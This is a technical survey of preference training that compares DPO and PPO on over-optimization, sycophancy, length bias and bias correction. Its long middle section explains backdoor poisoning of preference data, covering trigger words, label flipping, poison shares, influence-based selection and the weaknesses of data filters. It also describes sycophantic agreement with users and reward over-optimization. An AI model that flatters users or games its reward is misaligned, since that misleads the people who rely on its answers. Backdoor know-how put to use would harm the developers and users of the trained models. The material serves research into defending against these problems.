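$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. It peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies barely beat guessing. (*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that this work gives no explicit law for the amount of data.) A 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher gold score and gained less, but it peaked at about the same distance from the reference model as the smaller one.

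The gold model always marked the answer it scored higher as preferred, so by its standard the labels contained no mistakes or quirks. The decline must have come from errors the proxies made in learning from a finite set of labels. Correcting every label would therefore not be enough to prevent over-optimization.

A KL penalty didn't help much either. It kept the policy closer to where it started, but at any given distance the gold score was the same with or without it. Gao and colleagues compare its effect to early stopping and warn that this result may depend on their settings.

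DPO has no separate score to exploit, but its results also improve and then decline. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summaries with DPO, IPO and SLiC, using seven values of $\beta$ for each method. GPT-4 compared the policies' summaries with those in the dataset. For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved further from the reference model. With a weak penalty, most runs peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data.

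The 1-billion-parameter model drifted furthest, and its win rate declined almost at once. IPO was less prone to this decline than DPO, which is consistent with IPO's fixed target margin, and the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. The formula from the PPO experiments also fitted these win rates, but a simple quadratic in $d$ did about as well, so this is weak evidence that PPO and these methods follow the same law.

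The causes may differ. In reinforcement learning, the policy finds answers that the reward model overrates. In DPO, nothing scores the policy's new answers during training, so probability can move to bad ones. DPO's training statistics also don't show when to stop. Rafailov and colleagues found that, for models of the same size, neither the loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy predicted which policy would win more comparisons. So a developer has to judge newly written answers during training.

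### Agreeing with a mistaken user

A model is sycophantic if it agrees with users who are wrong, for example by accepting that Jacob Zuma is still president because the user believes it. Human comparisons favor agreement to some extent, but not consistently. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) measured how strongly answers validated the user in the Chatbot Arena, HH-RLHF and Community Alignment datasets. Chosen answers were somewhat more validating on average than rejected ones, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreeing was appropriate.

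Reward models show a similar mixture. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief to each. For every question, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on 30 to 40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers increased agreement with the mistake on these questions and reduced it on the others, as the theory predicts. The model was told which kind of answer to write, so the percentages may differ for answers that a model would give unprompted.

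For DPO, the clearest evidence comes from data without flattery. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested OLMo-3-7B on 1,000 multiple-choice questions that it answered correctly. After a simulated user objected in one of 11 ways, the model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time following supervised fine-tuning and 32% of the time following DPO.

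Only 4% of the DPO data is multi-turn conversations. Of roughly 260,000 pairs, 11 contain a factual correction by the user, and in none of those does the model give in to a false claim. The tendency to give in to objections came from the models that wrote the answers. In about half the pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen answer and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. The larger model gives in to objections 22.5 times as often as the smaller one.

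DPO on those pairs alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35%. Reversing the labels, so that the small model's answers became the chosen ones, lowered the rate to 0.6%. Across 15 pairs of source models, the log-ratio of their sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained model's rate. This makes sense given DPO's loss, because when one model writes all the chosen answers and another writes all the rejected ones, the reward that best explains the labels is the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities, which reflects every habit on which they differ.

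Six other direct methods, including IPO, raised the rate at least as much as DPO. Fine-tuning on the chosen answers alone had less than half the effect, so the contrast with the rejected answers matters. Removing up to 60,000 suspicious pairs hardly helped, which suggests the signal is spread thinly over the whole dataset. Blank and colleagues didn't train a reward model on the same pairs, but one could well pick up the same signal, since the reward models in Verhoeven and colleagues' study learned to favor the style of particular language models.

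### Correcting the reward or the loss

A reward model exists before the policy is trained on it, so developers can first score thousands of answers with it, look for unwanted patterns, and correct the model or subtract a penalty from its scores. DPO's implicit reward develops only as the policy changes, so developers have to make corrections in the data or the loss.

Singhal and colleagues tried balancing the data by removing pairs until longer and shorter answers were preferred equally often at each difference in length. The table shows the effect on the reward models.

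| Dataset | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, balanced | Correlation with length, original | Correlation with length, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 61.5% | 52.6% | 0.72 | −0.13 |
| Stack Exchange | 70% | 61.9% | 0.55 | −0.09 |
| RLCD | 80% | 73.1% | 0.67 | 0.62 |

Some loss of accuracy is expected because the test labels also favor longer answers. But balancing left the WebGPT model barely better than guessing and hardly changed the correlation on RLCD. It worked well only on Stack Exchange, where PPO with the balanced reward model produced answers of 148 tokens, shorter than before training. Judges preferred these to ordinary PPO's answers 57% of the time.

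Changes to the PPO stage helped less. Tripling the KL penalty on WebGPT reduced the average length from 230 tokens to 120, but the answers won only 45% of comparisons against those from ordinary PPO. Penalizing length often stopped the reward from improving at all.

For sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest change to the reward that keeps agreement from rising above the reference model's level. It subtracts a penalty from agreeing answers whenever the user is wrong:

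$$\lambda=\max\Big\{0,\;\beta\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\Big\}$$

where $m_1$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the reference model's agreeing answers and $m_0$ is the average over the rest. Applied to long answers in the opening example, the formula gives 0.20, exactly the fitted leaning. They haven't tested the penalty in training. It also requires a detector that recognizes agreement with a false belief, and a policy could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

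Park and colleagues derive a similar correction for DPO by adding a length term to the margin $m$:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(m+\alpha(|y_w|-|y_l|)\big)\big]$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in an answer. Suppose the longer answer has 20 extra tokens and wins 55% of the time. With $\alpha=0.01$ the length term is 0.2, which is enough to explain the 55% win rate, so the ideal margin is zero and training does not push the policy toward longer answers. In their experiments, the corrected models had win rates 15 to 20% higher than ordinary DPO models whose answers a stronger KL penalty had made equally short.

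The length correction addresses only length. When Rafailov and colleagues added the same term to their 2.8-billion-parameter runs, the win rate still rose and then fell. They suggest that the term might even make over-optimization worse.

### Suppressing one habit can strengthen another

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, show what can happen when a length penalty works as intended. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO and an existing reward model, subtracted a penalty for every token, and ran each setting with four random seeds.

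| | No length penalty | Strongest length penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Correct answers to open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Reinforcement learning without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy at the original model's levels, so the penalty caused both changes. Multiple-choice accuracy didn't change, so a developer who checked only that and length would have considered the penalty a success. Lamparth and colleagues attribute the result to correlated traits, since cautious wording adds length and reward models tend to favor confident answers. But the rise in confidence is small compared with the loss of accuracy, and shorter answers may also have left out useful reasoning.

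Length and flattery can be linked too. Eight models gave 14,375 answers to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. The answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others. A length penalty could therefore favor flattery, though the one in the GRPO experiment had no clear effect on sycophancy.

Checking the corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers can't rule out such a substitution. Lamparth and colleagues prove that the same reward model, with the same scores on the same test set, can lead to a real improvement or to a worse policy, depending on the reference model. Even knowing the true reward of every test answer doesn't help, because the trained policy writes different answers. The solution is to train a policy, or at least pick the highest-scoring of many new answers, and measure several traits in the result. They surveyed 30 published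 corrections and found none with enough information reported to show that a bias had gone rather than moved. Being able to inspect a reward model in advance is therefore a real but limited advantage of reinforcement learning.

Direct methods have the same problem. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) applied Park and colleagues' length term to a 0.5-billion-parameter model. With the term at its published strength, answers shrank to 138 tokens and 70% of them used Markdown formatting, compared with 62% after ordinary DPO. A weaker version removed most of the added length but made the implicit reward favor short answers too much.

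### When labelers share a leaning

Companies often check labels by having several people judge the same pair and measuring how often they agree. This catches careless labelers but not a taste that all the labelers share. Majority voting reduces independent mistakes, but it can strengthen a shared taste because it favors whichever answer each person is more likely to choose. If five people each have a 55% chance of choosing the longer of two equally good answers, the majority chooses it 59% of the time. With 101 people, the figure is 84%.

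Such a leaning could come from working conditions as well as taste. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that long exposure to distressing material might change which answers labelers reward, for instance toward quick emotional validation. Labelers on the same project would shift together, so averaging their ratings wouldn't remove the effect. The paper proposes a way to test this hypothesis but reports no measured effect. Datasets usually lack the records needed to check it, such as workloads, breaks and what each labeler had read before.

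Ferrara and colleagues prove that votes alone can't reveal a bias that all labelers share. If every labeler favors long answers by 0.2, the votes are the same as if long answers were better by 0.2 and no labeler were biased. The votes show only how labelers differ, so someone has to decide how much of their shared preference counts as quality.

Their method, BA-DPO, lets a developer name a trait and adds a bias term for it to the DPO margin. This term is much like the length term, but its strength is learned from the votes during training. To test the method, they added signatures with gender-coded first names to UltraFeedback answers and simulated 60 labelers who favored women's names by about 1.0 in log-odds on average, equivalent to choosing them 73% of the time. The 0.5-billion-parameter reference model signed with a woman's name half the time. DPO raised this to 96%, and BA-DPO to 55%.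 Using one bias for all labelers worked about as well as using a separate bias for each.

BA-DPO helped less with 227 real labelers. DPO made the same model's answers 96 tokens longer, and BA-DPO removed about half of that increase. These labelers favored Markdown formatting as strongly as length, by nearly 1.0 in log-odds, yet DPO barely changed how often the model used it. The strength of a preference in the labels is therefore a poor guide to how much one training run will amplify it. BA-DPO also doesn't remove a trait from the policy unless the developer names it. Ferrara and colleagues note that the same bias term could go into a reward model, but they tested it only with DPO.

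## Poisoned comparisons

Planted labeling errors can all favor the same behavior, unlike random ones. In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a trigger, such as an unusual word, to some of the prompts and reverses the preference labels for those prompts, so that the trained model behaves normally until someone uses the trigger.

Poisoning a small share of the dataset can be enough. If 1% of the comparisons contain the trigger, only 1% of all labels are wrong, and DPO and reward models both tolerate far more random errors than that. But every label is wrong for prompts with the trigger, so a model that can tell these prompts from ordinary ones should learn the opposite preference for them.

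### Misleading the reward model

In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) simulated such an attack on the roughly 42,500 comparisons in the harmlessness part of Anthropic's dialogue data. They poisoned a random share of the comparisons and trained reward models from Llama 2. The table shows how often the 7-billion-parameter reward model scored the safer answer higher.

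| Poisoned share | Accuracy without the trigger | Accuracy with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% |
| 4% | 74.0% | 30.4% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% |

A reward model that is right 74% of the time without the trigger would be right 26% of the time if the trigger reversed all its rankings. So poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons, or 212 of them, took the model about two-thirds of the way to a complete reversal, and poisoning 5% took it nearly all the way. Accuracy on ordinary comparisons didn't fall, so a developer who tested only those would have seen nothing wrong. Results were similar with a 13-billion-parameter reward model and with six other triggers.

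### From the reward model to the policy

Rando and Tramèr then trained policies of both sizes with PPO. Each policy answered 224 test prompts with and without the trigger, and a reward model trained on clean data scored the answers. The backdoor appeared in the policies only when the attacker had poisoned about 5% of the comparisons, and it was stronger at 10%. The 5% threshold was ten times the share that had corrupted the reward model. Answers to prompts without the trigger stayed as safe as before.

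The reward model's accuracy can't explain this threshold, because its accuracy with the trigger falls by only 2 points between 4% and 5% poison, while the policy changes from safe to harmful. Rando and Tramèr point to two other factors that grow with the poisoned share: how strongly the reward model favors harmful answers, and how many triggered prompts the policy trains on. The number of prompts matters because a policy that has learned to be safe rarely writes a harmful answer for PPO to reward. Similarly, the code-completion policy almost never wrote the planted file paths.

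When 3% of the comparisons were poisoned, the attack worked if PPO ran for two passes instead of one, though less well than at 5%. It also worked if all the poisoned comparisons concerned one harmful topic, but the behavior then spread little to other topics.

The attack depends on PPO reusing the prompts from the comparisons. If the developer took prompts from elsewhere, the trigger would never appear during PPO. The supervised fine-tuning data also contained the poisoned answers. A footnote says the attack works when they are left out of that data, but it gives no figures.

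Fine-tuning alone on the poisoned answers didn't produce a backdoor that worked on new prompts and topics. PPO therefore made the attack harder to carry out but more general when it succeeded.

### The same attack on DPO

Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?*, attacked DPO using the same dataset and the same kind of backdoor. They compared poisoning random preference pairs with poisoning the most influential ones, which the attacker finds using a model already trained on the clean data.

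The table shows how much the trigger lowered the safety of the answers after five passes through the data, as scored by a clean reward model. A drop near zero means there is no backdoor.

| Model | 0.5% random | 0.5% selected | 1% selected | 4% random | 4% selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.08 | 2.46 | 2.95 | 3.02 | 5.55 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.14 | 1.62 | 4.57 | 3.01 | 6.22 |
| Gemma 7B | −0.12 | 2.49 | 5.00 | 5.25 | 5.98 |

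Random poison had no clear effect at 0.5% but a large one at 4%. Selected poison had a clear effect at 0.5% on all three models, which Pathmanathan and colleagues describe as similar to the effect of 4 to 5% random poison. That holds for Llama 2 when GPT-4 rates the harm on a scale from 1 to 5: the averages are 3.42 for 0.5% selected poison and 3.43 for 4% random poison. By the measure in the table, 0.5% selected poison had between half and four-fifths of the effect of 4% random poison, and about 1% selected poison was needed to match 4% random poison on every model.

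The number of passes also matters. After two passes at 0.5%, GPT-4's average rating for Llama 2 was nearly the same with selected poison (2.09) as with random poison (1.99).

To select the most influential comparisons, an attacker needs the clean dataset and the model under attack, or one that behaves like it. An ordinary dishonest labeler wouldn't have these. The most influential comparisons for Llama 2 were almost entirely different from those for Mistral and Gemma, which shared 22% of their top 0.5%.

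The attack was much harder without a trigger, because the attacker only reverses labels and the poisoned comparisons contradict honest ones on the same kinds of prompts. In tests with Mistral 7B, reversing a selected 25% of the labels had about the same effect as reversing a random 50%. That 50% is close to the rate at which random flips start to reverse DPO's ideal margin.

### Is DPO easier to poison than PPO?

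Pathmanathan and colleagues claim a difference between DPO and PPO only when the attacker selects which examples to poison. When the examples were chosen at random, attacks on DPO succeeded with about 4 to 5% of the data poisoned, roughly the share that Rando and Tramèr had reported for PPO. Other researchers often cite the work without this qualification, as proof that DPO is easier to poison than PPO. For example, *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites it as having established DPO's greater vulnerability.

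The evidence on selected poison against PPO is limited and comes from Rando and Tramèr's paper. They chose the comparisons with the largest score gaps under a clean reward model and tested them against PPO only at a 3% share. According to Pathmanathan and colleagues, selection didn't make the attack on PPO more efficient. Compared with random poison, selected poison left the reward model's accuracy with the trigger higher at 0.5% (49.1% instead of 42.5%) but lower at 3% (29.0% instead of 38.2%). A better way of choosing comparisons might still work against PPO, but Pathmanathan and colleagues leave the search for one to future work.

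They ran both methods themselves only once, in an appendix. With 10% of the data poisoned at random, they trained DPO for two passes, and PPO for one pass after one pass of reward-model training. The results were similar, but 10% is about twice the share needed to compromise either method, so this test couldn't have detected a difference in their thresholds.

Newer results suggest that DPO is easier to poison than reward-model PPO when the poisoned examples are chosen at random. Sanderson and colleagues used the same Anthropic data and measured how often a model complied with harmful requests that contained the trigger. For Qwen3-1.7B trained with DPO, the rate was 92.8% when 1.5% of the data was poisoned and 100% at 2%. With a poisoned reward model and PPO, the rate stayed near zero even at 5%.

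It is unclear which model the PPO result describes. The caption names Qwen3-1.7B, but in the same chart a combined attack on fine-tuning and the reward model succeeds, and according to the text, Qwen3-1.7B resisted that attack entirely. If the result does come from Qwen3-1.7B, it may reflect the model's small size more than PPO's robustness.

A test on Llama-3 8B avoids this problem. Poisoning 1% of the DPO data lowered the average safety score of triggered answers to −5.23, compared with 1.14 for answers without a trigger. Poisoning 3% of the reward model's data had almost no effect after PPO. In both runs, the fine-tuning data contained another backdoor with its own trigger. The PPO result agrees with Rando and Tramèr's threshold of 5%. The DPO result is surprising because 1% random poison had little effect on Llama 2 and Mistral in the earlier experiments.

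The choice of trigger alone could account for a difference of this size. Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *POISONBENCH*, used DPO to make models mention a chosen name and repeated the attack with eight triggers. On Llama-3-8B, the increase in answers containing the name ranged from 5 to 97 percentage points. A threshold such as 4% or 5% therefore applies only to the setup in which it was measured, and comparing thresholds from different papers is unreliable. DPO is probably easier to poison than PPO under conditions like those of Sanderson and colleagues, but how much easier is unknown.

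### A theorem that favors DPO

*Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* reaches the opposite conclusion for linear models of the reward and the policy, both built on fixed features of each answer. The attacker knows the whole setup, can add comparisons with any difference in features between the two answers, and wants training to produce a particular target policy. Both methods reach their exact optimum, and both losses include a penalty of strength $\lambda$ on the size of the weights, which for DPO pulls the policy's weights toward the reference model's.

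Let $D$ be the distance between the target policy's weights and the reference model's, and let $n$ be the number of clean comparisons. Leaving out a small allowance for error, the attacker must add at least this many comparisons to control DPO:

$$\frac{\lambda D^2}{0.28}-n$$

The theorem compares this number with one that is enough to control RLHF. The paper concludes that DPO becomes less susceptible relative to RLHF as the target moves further from the reference model.

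With $\lambda=1$ and 42,500 clean comparisons, the DPO bound is above zero only if $D$ is greater than about 109, a distance that can change the log-odds between two answers by as much as 218. The theorem gives no information about closer targets.

The comparison also depends heavily on the weight penalty. If the reward and the policy use the same features, DPO's loss is the reward-model loss with the reward weights replaced by $\beta$ times the change in the policy's weights. The same $\lambda$ therefore penalizes DPO's implicit reward $1/\beta^2$ times as strongly as the explicit reward, or 100 times as strongly when $\beta=0.1$. When there are no clean comparisons, the theorem's ratio is also about $1/\beta^2$, regardless of the distance. Ordinary DPO has no such penalty, and with $\lambda=0$ the bound is never above zero. The theorem is therefore stronger evidence that a strong pull toward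 the reference model makes poisoning harder than it is evidence that DPO itself does.

The theorem and the experiments can both be right because they concern different attacks. In the theorem, the attacker builds ideal comparisons against either method and must control the whole policy. In the experiments, the attacker reverses existing labels and needs only harmful answers after a trigger. The only selection method that clearly worked in the experiments was for DPO. The experiments also train large networks for a few passes instead of finding an exact optimum.

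### The cost of reversing labels

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, analyze attacks on DPO that only reverse existing labels, for policies of the same simple form. They prove that reversing a given label changes the gradient by the same amount throughout training. As in PrivDPO, the reversal changes the factor scaling the pair's update by exactly 1, so the gradient changes by $\beta$ times the difference between the two answers' features.

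No feature list is longer than 1, so one reversal shifts the gradient by at most $2\beta$. To make the target policy the exact result of training, the attacker has to cancel the clean data's gradient at that policy, $g$. The number of reversed labels must therefore be at least

$$\frac{\|g\|}{2\beta}$$

If $g$ has a length of 40 and $\beta=0.1$, the attacker needs at least 200 reversals, and may need more if the available comparisons don't point in useful directions. Deciding whether any set of reversals would work is computationally hard in general.

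Yang and colleagues point out that a smaller $\beta$ makes each reversal weaker, so the attacker may need more of them. But in experiments by Pathmanathan and colleagues, a smaller $\beta$ made poisoning more effective and let the policy move further from the reference model. The formula is compatible with this result because the clean comparisons' part of $g$ also contains a factor of $\beta$, so $\beta$ cancels everywhere except in the part from the weight penalty, which ordinary DPO lacks.

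A reward model with fixed features has the same property, so this analysis gives no reason to think that either method is easier to attack.

### Attacks that need no trigger

Reversing 25% of a dataset's labels is impractical, but an attacker with a narrower goal may need to poison much less of the data. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried to make a model mention a chosen company or group favorably or unfavorably, whatever the prompt. They added new comparisons amounting to 1% of a dataset of Reddit answers and 4.6% of Anthropic's helpfulness data, and also added poisoned answers to the fine-tuning data.

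The experiments used best-of-N sampling instead of PPO for reinforcement learning. The policy generated 32 answers to each prompt, a reward model selected the best one, and the policy was trained on the selected answers. An attack counted as successful if, after three rounds, at least 10% of the top-ranked answers to test prompts contained the intended mention and that share had been rising. By this measure, 18 of 24 attacks succeeded. In 10 of the 12 attacks meant to produce a favorable mention, the share was at least 95%.

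Such a small share can work because few honest comparisons contradict the poisoned ones. Thousands of comparisons in the harmlessness data teach the model to avoid harmful answers, but few honest ones bear on whether an answer should praise a particular soft drink, so the poisoned ones supply most of the evidence.

The poisoned fine-tuning data probably also contributed much to the attack's success. The attack succeeded whenever the fine-tuned model already produced the intended mention in more than 5.3% of its answers. At that rate, 82% of groups of 32 answers contain at least one mention for the reward model to select. At a rate of 0.1%, only 3% of groups do. With one exception, attacks succeeded only if the reward model was also strongly biased, scoring the poisoned answer above the originally chosen one in at least 82.8% of test pairs.

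### Comparing direct methods

Fu and colleagues tested five direct methods against the same backdoor attack on Llama-2-7B. One of them, SimPO, is a variant of DPO without a reference model. The table shows how many percentage points the poisoned model's scores moved from those of a model trained on clean data, averaged over attacks on helpfulness and harmlessness. The scores come from a public reward model.

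| Method | Drop with the trigger | Change without the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 30.0 | 6.5 |
| Robust DPO | 28.6 | 4.9 |
| SLiC | 28.4 | 4.6 |
| SimPO | 27.6 | 4.3 |
| IPO | 22.7 | 11.6 |

IPO resisted the attack best. Fu and colleagues suggest this is partly because it overfits less than DPO, which would be consistent with its fixed target margin. But IPO's behavior also changed most on prompts without the trigger, so some of the poison's effect may have spread to them.

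Robust DPO, whose correction assumes random flips, did hardly better than DPO. Here the flips all affect prompts with the trigger.

In another test, every prompt stated the current year. The clean comparisons used 2022 and 2023, and the poisoned ones used 2024 and 2025. After DPO, Llama-3-8B scored about 63 for helpfulness on the clean years and 27 on the poisoned ones. For 2026 and 2027, which never appeared in training, it scored 28 and 32. The model had learned a trigger closer to "2024 or later" than to the two exact years, so a developer can't rule out a backdoor by testing only the triggers found in the data.

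Larger models weren't consistently safer. When Fu and colleagues used 3% poison to make models mention a chosen name, the name's frequency rose by an average of less than 1 percentage point for Yi-1.5-9B and 82 points for Qwen-1.5-14B. The frequency grew roughly exponentially with the poisoned share. For Llama-3-8B and one of the names, their fitted formula gives a frequency of 0.06% with no poison, 0.12% at a 0.5% share and 4.5% at 3%. These figures suggest that a minimal amount of poison has little effect in this case, although Fu and colleagues conclude that it can change a model substantially.

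### Backdoors from an earlier stage

Preference training can also suppress a backdoor that came from fine-tuning. Sanderson and colleagues poisoned 2% of the refusal examples in their fine-tuning data, and the models then complied with more than 90% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. DPO on clean comparisons and PPO with a clean reward model each reduced this rate to nearly zero.

With PPO, poisoning only the reward model failed, and so did poisoning only the fine-tuning data, but poisoning both largely succeeded in the bigger models. This would be expected if PPO's main protection is that the policy rarely writes harmful answers, because poisoned fine-tuning makes such answers common enough for the reward model to reinforce. Despite Rando and Tramèr's footnote, the result also raises the question of how much their attack depended on the poison in their fine-tuning data.

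With DPO, poisoning 0.5% of the fine-tuning data and 1% of the comparisons produced a 100% success rate, compared with 92.8% for poisoning 1.5% of the comparisons alone. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that an attacker does better by splitting a fixed amount of poison between the two stages. But the percentages are of datasets of different sizes. The 0.5% in fine-tuning is about 23 of 4,500 refusal examples, while 0.5% of Anthropic's harmlessness data would be more than 200 comparisons. The split attack therefore used fewer poisoned examples in total.

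They also argue that clean preference training deactivates a backdoor planted during fine-tuning without removing it. The combined attacks don't establish this, because the preference data in those runs was never clean. In the closest test, clean DPO came between poisoned fine-tuning and PPO with a poisoned reward model. The backdoor in Llama-3 8B did not come back, which is evidence against the claim. A backdoor planted during DPO did persist through PPO with a poisoned reward model.

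The paper's appendix describes GRPO as robust to poisoned preferences because it needs no preference labels, but that is true only when a fixed rule or a program supplies the reward. Developers also use GRPO with learned reward models, as in the length-penalty experiment, and poisoned comparisons could corrupt those models.

### Filtering the data

Pathmanathan and colleagues tested three filters on datasets in which 5% of the comparisons were poisoned, and all three missed most of the poison. The filters looked for comparisons with unusual internal representations, unusual gradients or a high loss. Once a model has learned what the trigger means, the poisoned labels fit its predictions and no longer look like mistakes. PLC-DPO would probably miss them too, because it treats a label as correct if the policy already fits it.

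Removing the 10% of comparisons with the lowest loss caught about 60% of the selected poison, but it didn't work well against random poison. An attacker who expected this filter could give up some efficiency to avoid it.

Filters for fine-tuning data can fail too. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) built poisoned data that planted backdoors in a model and raised its benchmark scores, giving developers a reason to use the data. In some tests, a language model generated new training examples from the poisoned data, and a filter then removed those too similar to the benchmark's questions. The backdoors still worked at least 90% of the time. Clean preference training weakened backdoors in the experiments by Sanderson and colleagues, and it might weaken these. But these backdoors produce wrong answers and needless refusals, which a harmlessness dataset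 may do little to correct.

Controlling where the data comes from looks more promising. Baumgärtner and colleagues used a clean reward model to choose among a poisoned policy's answers, and it rarely picked answers with the mentions the attacker wanted until most of the answers contained them. They recommend taking the reward model's data and the fine-tuning data from different sources. With PPO, a developer can also take the training prompts from a third source, which would keep the trigger out of PPO training.

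DPO offers fewer chances to separate sources, because the prompt, both answers and the label come from one record. Protecting the prompts would still help, since an attacker who can't insert a trigger has to reverse far more labels. In Anthropic's dataset, the same person wrote the prompt and chose between the answers. Rando and Tramèr suggest giving those jobs to different people.

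## The same data through both methods

Several groups have trained policies with DPO and with PPO on the same comparisons and judged the answers. PPO usually did better. But PPO adds a reward model, fresh answers and sometimes new prompts all at once, so other studies keep the loss fixed and change only where the answers or labels come from.

### Dialogue and safety

Xu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on Anthropic's dialogue data with DPO, PPO and iterative DPO. The iterative runs repeated DPO on new answers from the policy, labelled by a learned reward model. The table shows each policy's average score from a public reward model not used in training, and how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's answers to the chosen answers in the dataset.

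| | Reward score | Won | Tied | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.611 | 55% | 21% | 24% |
| Iterative DPO | 0.678 | 55% | 18% | 27% |
| PPO | 0.718 | 57% | 21% | 22% |

The fine-tuned starting model scored 0.532, so PPO gained more than twice as much reward as DPO. The difference was smaller when GPT-4 compared the two directly, with PPO's answer winning 42% of the time, DPO's winning 30%, and the rest tied. Against iterative DPO, PPO won 36% to 28%. The public reward model may overstate PPO's lead if it shares a bias, such as one toward long answers, with the reward model used to train PPO.

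Xu and colleagues also used SafeRLHF, a dataset that labels helpfulness and safety separately. They marked the more helpful answer as chosen if both were safe, and the safer one otherwise. In the table, a helpfulness of zero means that a model is as helpful as Beaver, which the dataset's creators released.

| Training | Safe answers | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 41.6% | −2.62 |
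| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after fine-tuning on safe answers | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| The same, without pairs of two unsafe answers | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| The same, also without pairs of two safe answers | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Iterative DPO, four rounds | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO | 99.5% | 1.69 |
| PPO after fine-tuning on safe answers | 99.6% | 4.47 |

DPO depended heavily on its starting model, which had been trained on a different dataset and wrote answers unlike those in SafeRLHF. Fine-tuning on the safe answers first raised DPO's safety rate by 16 percentage points but barely raised PPO's.

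The paper concludes from its main comparison that PPO's answers are more helpful than those of the DPO version that is 95.8% safe. That version was at an obvious disadvantage because Xu and colleagues had removed the pairs in which both answers were safe, the only pairs whose labels reflect helpfulness. With those pairs included, DPO was more helpful than the first PPO run, though about a fifth of its answers were unsafe. No version of DPO matched PPO on both helpfulness and safety.

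Iterative DPO reached 99.7% safety by its second round, but its helpfulness stayed near −3 throughout. A labeling reward model that mostly tracked safety would produce this pattern, but the paper doesn't test that explanation.

### Code, where no preference data is involved

PPO's largest wins in the same paper came on programming problems. The reward was 10 if a program passed all its test cases and 0 if it didn't, so PPO needed neither human comparisons nor a learned reward model. These results concern how well each method optimizes a nearly perfect signal and don't show what it learns from preference data.

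The table shows the share of introductory problems in APPS, a set of programming tasks, that each version of Code Llama solved within five attempts.

| Parameters | Fine-tuned | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 30.0% | 20.9% | 29.4% |
| 13 billion | 33.7% | 33.0% | 36.4% |
| 34 billion | 38.6% | 34.2% | 44.4% |

PPO helped the two larger models and slightly hurt the smallest, while iterative DPO hurt all three. On CodeContests, a harder set, ordinary DPO reduced the 34-billion-parameter model's success rate from 15.2% to zero, and the model wrote meaningless fragments of code. PPO raised the rate from the same 15.2% to 22.4%.

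DPO's failure here might come from the source of the answers, since bad labels can't explain it. If all five of the starting model's attempts at an APPS problem failed, Xu and colleagues took the chosen answer from the dataset. The pair then consisted of a correct program written by someone else and a broken one written by the model. A policy can fit such a pair by learning to tell the two styles apart, much as OLMo learned the habits of the models that wrote its DPO data. So these runs don't show how iterative DPO performs when both answers come from the policy.

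PPO's results depended on tuning. With the largest model, a basic version using small batches solved only 18.0% of the introductory problems, less than half the rate before reinforcement learning. Rescaling the rewards within each batch, using larger batches and slowly updating the reference model raised the rate to 44.4%. On dialogue, the same changes raised the reward score only from 0.706 to 0.718. Poor tuning could therefore have reversed the comparison between PPO and DPO on code, but not on dialogue.

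### How much the method matters

A lead for PPO means more when other choices provide a scale. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, compared the two methods on five preference datasets and also varied the data, the reward model and the prompts. The largest gains they report are:

| Change | Largest gain |
|---|---|
| Better preference data | 8 percentage points, on instruction following and truthfulness |
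| PPO instead of DPO | 2.5 points on mathematics, 1.2 in general domains |
| A larger reward model for PPO | 5 points on mathematics, very little elsewhere |
| Extra unlabeled prompts for PPO | The smallest effect overall |

These are best cases on different tests, so their exact order is uncertain. But a developer with a weak dataset would probably gain more by replacing it than by switching to PPO.

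The small effect of a larger reward model is surprising if PPO's advantage comes from scoring answers accurately. One possible reason, from Razin and colleagues' work on reward models as teachers, is that a more accurate reward model doesn't necessarily train a better policy. The weak effect of extra prompts suggests that training on unlabeled prompts contributes little to PPO's lead. The main remaining explanations for that lead are the reward model and the fresh answers.

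### What the fixed answers cover

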